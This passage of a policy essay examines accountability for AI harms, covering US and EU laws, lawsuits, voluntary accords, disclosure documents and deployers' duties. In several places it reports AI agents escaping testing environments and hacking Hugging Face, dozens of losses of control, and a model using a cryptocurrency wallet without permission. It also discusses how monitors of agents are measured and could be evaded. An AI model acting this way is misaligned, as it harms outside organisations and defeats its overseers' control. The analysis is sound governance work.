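Even a powerful forum may struggle to establish who should answer to it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Decisions pass through many people, and those who made them often leave before the results appear. An organisation's conduct may then come from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

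AI extends the problem across several organisations. Imagine that a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a patient dies after the system ranks them too low. The developer had tested the model on very few elderly patients and mentioned this only in a long technical file. The hospital bought the system without reading the file and then cut the number of nurses on duty. The nurse that night had ninety seconds per patient and accepted the ranking. The developer, the hospital and the nurse can each truthfully say that the death would probably not have happened without what the other two did.

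Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed:

1. *Corporate accountability* treats the organisation as a single actor, so the forum doesn't have to identify the individuals at fault. In this example there are two organisations, and each can blame the other.
2. *Hierarchical accountability* makes the person at the top answer for everyone below. The hospital's director can question the nurse but has no authority over the developer's engineers, so the chain of command breaks at the contract between the two organisations.
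3. Under *collective accountability*, any member can answer for the whole organisation. Bovens thinks this suits only special cases, such as small cabinets. Here it could punish the nurse for a purchasing decision.
4. *Individual accountability* judges each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers it much the fairest when it comes to punishment, but the forum needs good evidence of who knew and did what.

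No single method works well here. A sensible forum would first make each organisation answer for the decisions it controlled, the developer for its testing and warnings and the hospital for its purchase and staffing. It would turn to individuals only where the records showed a personal failing. Starting with the nurse would leave the causes of the death in place, although it would be easiest because the nurse made the last visible decision.

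Some American states are already suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. The Florida Attorney General seeks to hold him personally liable for alleged reckless and wilful conduct. Texas also named him in a consumer protection case over ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (2026).

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI policy, argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that AI systems should not themselves be held accountable. Law deters people because they suffer when they lose liberty, property or status, and nobody can yet build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. If the law made AI systems responsible for harm, the people behind them could pass their obligations to the systems and carry on as before. Bryson says that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate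 shell company". She would hold accountable either the manufacturer or whoever owns or operates the system, and would make software developers liable unless they could prove they had taken proper care.

Bryson points out that society has held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though human brains are far harder to inspect than software. This is a reply to the objection that modern AI is too complex or autonomous for anyone to answer for it. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank employee can explain a decision in testimony, while a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its output. But the developer's managers can still explain why they released the model and what they knew about it.

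The same point is central to the dispute over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) rejects the image of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Duball reports that a separate class action also denies that the agents' autonomy is a sufficient defence.

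### Promises that mislead the public

A voluntary promise can create legal risk for the company that makes it, because consumer protection law forbids businesses from misleading the public. If a developer announces that it tests every model in isolation but does not, it may have broken the law by making the announcement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. For a first breach of this ban, it typically seeks an order to stop, and it can pursue fines if the company breaks that order. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Such an inquiry requires companies to explain their conduct and answer questions,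 and judgment would come later, if at all. Duball notes that President Trump left out the FTC when, at the White House in September, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and failed to follow its own internal policies.

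California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of a lack of openness. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The company also says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. The state's claims remain allegations until a court rules.

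California is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to make it return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting one for each of 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting one for each of a million misled users would cost them $5 billion together. For public safety, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either penalty.

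Private groups can sue under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with three other nonprofits, asks a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The complaint relies heavily on warnings by the companies and their leaders that AI could cause catastrophe. These warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger. But a frank warning is different from a false assurance, and if courts treated the two alike, executives would have good reason to stop giving warnings.

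Deceptive-practice law also encourages companies to make vague promises. A company worried about lawsuits would rather promise a model that is "transparent by design" than promise to set up a committee by a fixed date. Laws that require companies to publish specific commitments can partly correct this.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that states which catastrophic risks they test for and what they will do about them. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

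This turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. A developer could, for example, write the White House accord's outside evaluations and board committee into its safety framework. If it then ignored them, the state could seek a penalty, whereas the White House has no stated power to do so.

The developer still chooses most of its framework's content. SB 53 requires it to describe its risk thresholds but doesn't set them, and a cautious company that promises more than a careless one may expose itself to more claims. The developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see that it had lowered its standards.

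SB 53 contains a modest version of radical transparency. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer can make these redactions without prior approval from an independent reviewer.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. The group can compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises and publicise any gap, but it can't sue over it under this law.

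The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers some events that kill or injure people, catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself revealed the attack.

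OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not an agent that only broke into its own developer's computers. OpenAI asked separately for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls.

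New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. It has already opened registration for large developers, and the state attorney general has created a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

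New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, but the reports will not be covered by New York's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California also exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Developers in both states therefore answer to officials, and the public has to trust those officials to question them well.

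The RAISE Act's penalties are small. New York's legislators cut the original maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (2026). A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. A single fine is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major release, although repeated violations, bad publicity and evidence that comes out in court could cost a company much more.

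### The European Union's code with a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier penalties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions. Providers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

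The act's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the law, while other companies must show it another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it didn't have to follow the Code's methods, but it remained subject to the act.

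This arrangement nearly satisfies Bovens's whole definition while still allowing a voluntary commitment. The Commission is the forum, and it can demand documents, question the company, evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Code also gives the company and the Commission a more detailed standard than "responsible development".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
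|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office handling registration and reports | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
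| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. But a high maximum only deters a company that expects the Commission to use it, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months.

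### Investors and customers

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks to the business. If they make materially false statements, investors can sue and the securities regulator can act. A developer that told investors it had an independent safety committee, when the committee had never met, could face a claim even if the White House did nothing.

Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares, and its filings are already unusually direct about risk. Duball reports that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of the harm that autonomous systems could cause. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, the company added in a November amendment that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

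Securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from those of the public. A company can also satisfy the law by warning that something might go wrong, without promising to prevent it. The warnings are still useful to outsiders, because executives have a legal reason to be accurate in a prospectus but not in a speech.

Deployers can enforce promises more directly through contracts. A bank buying an AI system could copy the developer's public promises into the purchase agreement, require notice of serious incidents and reserve the right to bring in an auditor. If the developer broke these terms, the bank could claim damages or cancel the agreement. It would only have to prove that the developer had breached the contract, not that the public promise had misled anyone.

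Enforcing a promise through a contract works best for large buyers. A small school will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, and a pupil whom the system treats unfairly is not a party to the contract. Governments have more bargaining power, but they can use it to weaken a developer's duties as well as to strengthen them. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a federal contract could relieve the developer of a state duty.

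### Voluntary agreements or binding rules

Trump himself described the White House accord as "morally binding", and the phrase has some meaning. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an academic overview, accepts that a duty to explain can be formal, moral or practical. But a moral duty meets only one part of Bovens's definition of accountability, which also requires somebody to ask for the explanation and be able to act if it is poor.

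Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Euronews used the same idea in its headline, *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Critics object to self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR, in remarks quoted by Duball, that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

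The best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and another three to come into force. The six companies signed the accord about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, with the first deadlines three months later. Congress was at an impasse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". For companies willing to act, even a limited agreement can bring in some safeguards sooner.

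Supporters also value flexibility, since AI changes faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. SB 53 is better evidence, because within seven months of taking effect it had failed to cover one of the most serious AI incidents to date. A voluntary agreement could have required disclosure of such incidents without a new bill, but none of the accord's four commitments, as reported, requires it.

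Voluntary practice can also make later legislation easier. SB 53's opening findings credit major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry practice, which gave legislators something workable to require. Legislators went further because, according to the same findings, not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

Opponents argue that without an enforcer, a company can keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop the others. They also object to letting a developer decide for itself what to reveal. If California's figures are right, the gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures is an example of what can happen when it does. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the July attack when SB 53 did not require it to, but one voluntary disclosure doesn't show that it would disclose the next attack.

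The second argument is that voluntary agreements delay legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal law, which Trump still opposes. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, argues in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that technology companies have long presented themselves as too new for existing rules, and that the public has later suffered for it. She cites a poll in which 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI. The poll shows that the accord falls short of what most voters want, but not that it caused the delay. Congress had failed to agree before the companies signed anything, although the accord does give opponents of legislation a reason to wait.

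Voluntary deals can also exclude people who have to live with them, and outsiders can't hold a company to terms they can't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an earlier voluntary framework, settled by the government and leading AI companies in August 2026, remained private, which annoyed smaller developers.

On balance, the case for binding rules is strongest where honesty would hurt the company most, above all in reporting its own failures. Voluntary standards make more sense for technical methods that may be out of date within a year, such as how to test a particular ability. The EU takes roughly this approach, with fixed legal duties and a Code of Practice that experts can revise. The White House accord is flexible but lacks the fixed legal duties. The companies that signed it could give it some legal force by writing its terms into the safety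 frameworks that California can enforce.

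## What developers would have to publish

Six kinds of document would let outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it did. Leading developers already publish versions of most of them, and laws in California, New York and the EU require some. How much each document must contain for a reader to check anything with it is still an open question.

| Document | Minimum content | What a reader could then check |
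|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A measurable threshold for each risk, the test for it, the action that follows and the person who decides | Whether the developer acted when a model reached the threshold |
| System card | The exact version tested, every planned test with its result, the test conditions and the remaining doubts | Whether the results justified release under the framework |
| Report on internal models | Which unreleased models staff use, for what work, with what access and monitoring | Whether risks arise before any release |
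| Incident report | Sequence of events, cause, harm and repair, plus a count of all incidents in the period | Whether failures are becoming rarer or the company is reporting fewer of them |
| Training summary | Types and shares of data, rights to use it, handling of personal data, total computing power | Whether the data was lawful, and whether test questions had leaked into it |
| Record of commitments | Original wording, due date, current status, and every change with its reason | Whether the company kept its word |

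### Safety frameworks

Much of a safety framework's value comes from setting thresholds before training a model, when the company doesn't yet know whether they will be inconvenient. Once the company has a finished product and waiting customers, it has a strong incentive to judge the model safe.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. Its August 2026 risk report rated this danger as low and, according to a summary on the investing platform Webull, concluded that its models had not reached the threshold for extra safeguards. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes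 METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

Outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic had published a threshold and let METR see the evidence. The argument also shows that a framework must define precisely what it measures. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its *previous* pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. These two comparisons give different results. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI was speeding up the work by a factor of about 1.7. On the same evidence, a company could pass a "twice as fast" threshold under one definition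 and stay below it under the other.

A framework also has to commit the developer to publishing its results. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI had force because the group could cite such a commitment.

### System cards

A system card describes one model's abilities, the tests it went through, the risks that remain and the safeguards in place. The card should identify the exact version, because developers often keep training a model after the first tests. It should also list the tests the developer planned and then dropped, and state whether the testers had switched the safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could do with the model, and a test without them measures what someone who stole it could do.

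According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its research had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or more. This was useful because readers could compare it with METR's estimate of about 2, which came about six weeks later. But METR also gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic's estimate has no upper limit, and the upper limit matters more to anyone deciding whether a model is safe.

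Cards should also disclose when a test is saturated, meaning that models score so close to 100% that it can no longer register improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* handles a similar problem well. It reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could then measure. Without "at least", readers would have mistaken 16 hours for the model's limit.

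### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing about a more capable model that only staff use. This can hide the main trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump, but the unreleased models rule that argument out.

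Anthropic has been unusually open about the weaknesses in its figures on internal use. It reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In another comparison, its best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of cases, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. The company disclosed that it had used 129 cases, had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher took a detour, and had used a separate Claude model as the judge. A reader can calculate from the number of cases that each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points from chance alone.

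The biggest omission is in the evidence on how much AI now speeds up the company's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table comes close to the public list of withheld items that radical transparency requires, although readers still have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

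Readers can also learn little about Anthropic's rivals from its figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, AI companies have no common way to measure such research.

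### Incident reports

An incident report should explain what happened, which model was involved, how long the problem went unnoticed, who found it, what harm followed and what the developer changed. It should also give the total number of comparable incidents in the same period, so that readers can tell whether the developer has published reports on all of them or only a few.

In October 2026 EconoTimes reported OpenAI's disclosure that a research model had used a wallet without permission on Sepolia, a cryptocurrency test network whose coins have no real value. The model had checked 362 addresses and found one funded account. This detail makes the disclosure useful because it suggests the model searched persistently rather than stumbling on an open account. But if the figures in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control.

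Developers should count near misses too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish figures on how well they oversee their AI agents. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives Anthropic's results. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system, which examines completed work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer.

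These numbers measure how much monitoring takes place but not how well it works. A monitor that missed half of all dangerous actions would record fewer blocks than one that caught them all, so the agents might look safer. In a Korean guide to the figures, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Park (2026) notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known misbehaviour, and would need an independent team to try to get past it.

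### Training data and computing power

Several groups need a summary of how a developer trained its model. Writers and publishers want to know whether the developer used their work. Scientists need to know whether the training data included test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Governments treat the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which models deserve scrutiny.

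In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies had previously kept this information private. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text, before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. A falling curve means better raw models, so outsiders now have some idea of how fast the two companies are improving. But they can't tell from a curve what data or how many chips produced it. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so readers can compare two companies' curves directly only if both used the same text.

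Anthropic's September figures also showed that safety research received 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort. A week is also short enough that a single large training run could change the percentage considerably. Park suggests that outsiders would need the definition of each category and a chance to re-sort a random sample of the data themselves.

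### A record of commitments

A developer could keep one public page listing each promise in its original words, with its due date and status, so that readers don't have to compare versions of a policy to discover that a promise has disappeared. If the developer changed a promise, it would add the new wording, the reason, and whether it made the change before or after doing something the old wording forbade.

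Each of the six signatories to the White House accord would have four ready-made entries. Anthropic could add a fifth, based on its September statement that it planned to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The entry would list the organisations, the date they started and any access the company refused them.

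A good record would also include changes in the company's confidence. According to Webull, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had become less sure of its assessment of AI-led research because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. But a promise to avoid "too much training pressure" is too vague for any company to mark as kept or broken.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the best systematic evidence on disclosure. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they have made particular facts public, such as where a model's training data came from, what the model can do and how people use it. Each satisfactory answer earns one point.

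The latest edition of the index, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, each submitted a report on a flagship model. The index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts the average at 41, four points above the average in the first edition in 2023.

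This fall exaggerates any growth in secrecy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original questions, and that several became harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly five points of the fall. The index is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure is poor than that it is getting worse.

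The companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models and with what effects. The models' use and effects matter most to the wider public, and some of the missing information has little to do with trade secrets. Stanford HAI found that the 13 companies shared almost nothing about the environmental or social impact of building and running their models.

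IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, so it probably has less to lose by revealing its methods. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publishing rankings will do little more than bring the worst companies up to average.

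The index is a limited guide to 2026 because newer models have since replaced the ones it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. It also scores disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, instead invites organisations to describe in their own words how they manage AI risks. Its Hiroshima reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) administers, has 39 open-ended questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider human interests.

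*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, reviews the first reporting cycle. It draws on all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, 110 survey responses and interviews. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Three had fewer than ten employees.

The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on a single model. Companies told the OECD they were unsure whether to write about their organisation or particular systems. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took other approaches. About a third answered some questions by referring to their own earlier answers.

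The OECD's own review, published in September 2025, drew on the first 20 reports and described how organisations said they handled risk, transparency and governance. It did not examine the experience of organisations that had not taken part. Bogen and colleagues sought out such organisations and asked what readers needed. They concluded that the framework's flexibility had attracted a varied group of participants but had made their reports harder to compare and left the intended audience unclear. They also recommended stronger verification. At present, readers cannot tell from a report whether a company does what it claims.

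Writing such a report can still benefit a company even if few people read it. Answering the questions gave some organisations a reason to improve immature procedures and gave others a chance to coordinate teams that worked separately.

### Checking a claim: did Claude lead 26% of the work?

Anthropic's most quoted figure from September 2026 is its estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Because this claim is better documented than most, it is a good test of what an outsider would need to check it.

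**The meaning of "led".** Anthropic used a scale that *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed for tracking the automation of AI research. It runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, AI does a meaningful share of the task and people guide it closely. At level 4, a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. Claude worked at level 3 or above in more than 90% of the measured work, and at level 5 in none of it.

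The everyday meaning of "led" is broader than the scale's. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes AI leadership as making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Under the scale's definition, Claude could lead a task that a person had chosen for it. An outsider would therefore need examples from just above and just below the line between levels 3 and 4, showing, for instance, whether Claude still leads if an engineer corrects its approach twice.

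Anthropic drew its sample of about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, then grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Such records may miss the conversations in which people decide what to work on. People probably still make most of those decisions themselves, so the sample may overstate Claude's share. An outsider would also need to know whether a ten-minute repair counts as much as a month-long experiment.

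Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model, the judge, then assigned the levels. An outsider would need the judge's full instructions and the evidence it was given to repeat the rating. People who know the work should also rate a sample without seeing the judge's answers. A model from a rival developer could do the same, which would help to detect any tendency of Claude to rate Claude too favorably.

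A small bias in the judge could change the result considerably. Suppose 90% of tasks truly belonged at level 3 or 4, and the judge's only mistake was to rate one in ten of the level 3 tasks as level 4. Its result of 26% would then correspond to a true figure of about 19%. The low figure for February is some evidence against such a bias, because a judge that consistently made this mistake would probably have found more than 1% then too. But this evidence holds only if Anthropic used the same judge and instructions for both months.

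The published error range should combine sampling error with error from the judge's rating mistakes, which matters more. Sampling error alone would move the result by less than one percentage point either way if the 15,000 tasks were a simple random sample, but by more than four points if the 378 finest categories were the real sampling units.

A verifiable version of the claim might read as follows. The letters stand for figures that the company would fill in.

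> In August 2026, Claude led 26% (95% range: A to B) of AI research and development work at Anthropic, measured in the hours a skilled employee would have needed. "Led" means that a person set the goal, Claude chose the method and did most of the steps, and the person corrected its course at most once. We took a random sample of C tasks from every team that trains or tests models, and asked staff to log decisions made in meetings. We excluded D% of tasks as confidential. Two outside raters used our published instructions to rate 500 of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They agreed with Claude on E% of the tasks and gave F% a lower rating. A named auditor chose the 500 tasks and holds the records. We will repeat the measurement for February 2027 and publish the result.

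The 26% might change, because the new wording sets a stricter definition and counts tasks by their length. But an outsider could now detect if the claim was false. The auditor might find that the sample left out a team, or the outside raters might place half of Claude's "led" tasks at level 3. The extra work would be modest. At 20 minutes a task, each rater would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

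Even a perfect version of the index would measure only how the company divides its work. As EconoTimes notes, it doesn't test whether AI can match human researchers, so it can't support predictions that AI is about to overtake them.

### More paper or more knowledge

A sceptic could object that these requirements would produce longer reports without better informing the public. The Hiroshima reports give this objection some support, since sixty pages of a company's own prose can be less informative than a single well-defined number. A company could also bury an awkward result deep in a long report and later point out that it had disclosed it.

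The usual reply is to standardise the format. If every system card presented the same information in the same order, readers could quickly find unfavourable results and would notice an empty field as easily as a bad score. The Stanford index shows that this can work. It uses the same questions for every company, so anyone can see which companies don't disclose information about their training data.

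A useful format would have to specify the model version, the period, the unit of measurement and the definition of each term. All 24 Hiroshima participants worked from the same 39 questions, but their answers were hard to compare because each organisation chose what to write about. Anthropic's three measurements could be a starting point if other developers adopted the same definitions.

Standard formats also have drawbacks. Bogen and colleagues warn that a single form can be irrelevant or even misleading for organisations that differ in size and business. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants in the Hiroshima process and heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports. A fixed list of questions also goes out of date. The Stanford team had to revise its list after two editions, which made the scores harder to compare from year to year.

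A sensible compromise would be to start each document with a short standard summary, followed by the detailed evidence and a free-form section for risks that the form doesn't cover. Most readers would need only the summary, while specialists could trace any number in it to the test that produced it. When the form changed, developers could answer both the old and new questions for one year, so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the companies. A developer could still enter a false number, and only someone with access to its internal records could detect it.

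## What deployers would owe the people affected

A developer's documents describe how a model performs in general, but a patient whose insurer has refused to pay for treatment needs to know about that one decision. The insurer, as the deployer, made the decision and chose to use a model for it. It also sees what happens to the patient and has to deal with them if something goes wrong. However, deployers usually can't inspect the model itself. A hospital, for example, rarely knows what data the developer used for training, and the developer may not tell it when the product changes.

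Good general results can also hide poor local ones. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warned staff in American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, in a study published in 2021, it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. A hospital could learn this only by checking the model on its own patients. ai@cam (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the same point about healthcare, saying that institutions must also ask whether their particular staff are using the system safely for their particular purpose.

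The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and are less able to spot risks. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

### Seven duties and what they need from the developer

The Dumfries text, as reported, specifies that people can appeal to a human and that a human decides whether to deny care. The other duties in the table follow from the definitions of transparency and accountability, because people can't question a decision if they don't know that AI contributed to it or why it went against them.

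| Duty | What the deployer does | What the developer must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells people that AI plays a part in the decision | A list of the product's AI features, including any that an update adds |
| Reason | States the facts and the rule behind the decision | The inputs that most affected the output, and how far to trust that account |
| Named person | Names someone who can change the decision | An override that works without the developer's permission |
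| Appeal | Has a different person look at the case afresh | The input and output as they stood, and the model version |
| Assessment before use | Tests the system on its own cases, with its own staff | Test results by patient group, known failures and a trial copy |
| Monitoring | Tracks outcomes, overrides and successful appeals | Warning of updates, and of failures at other customers |
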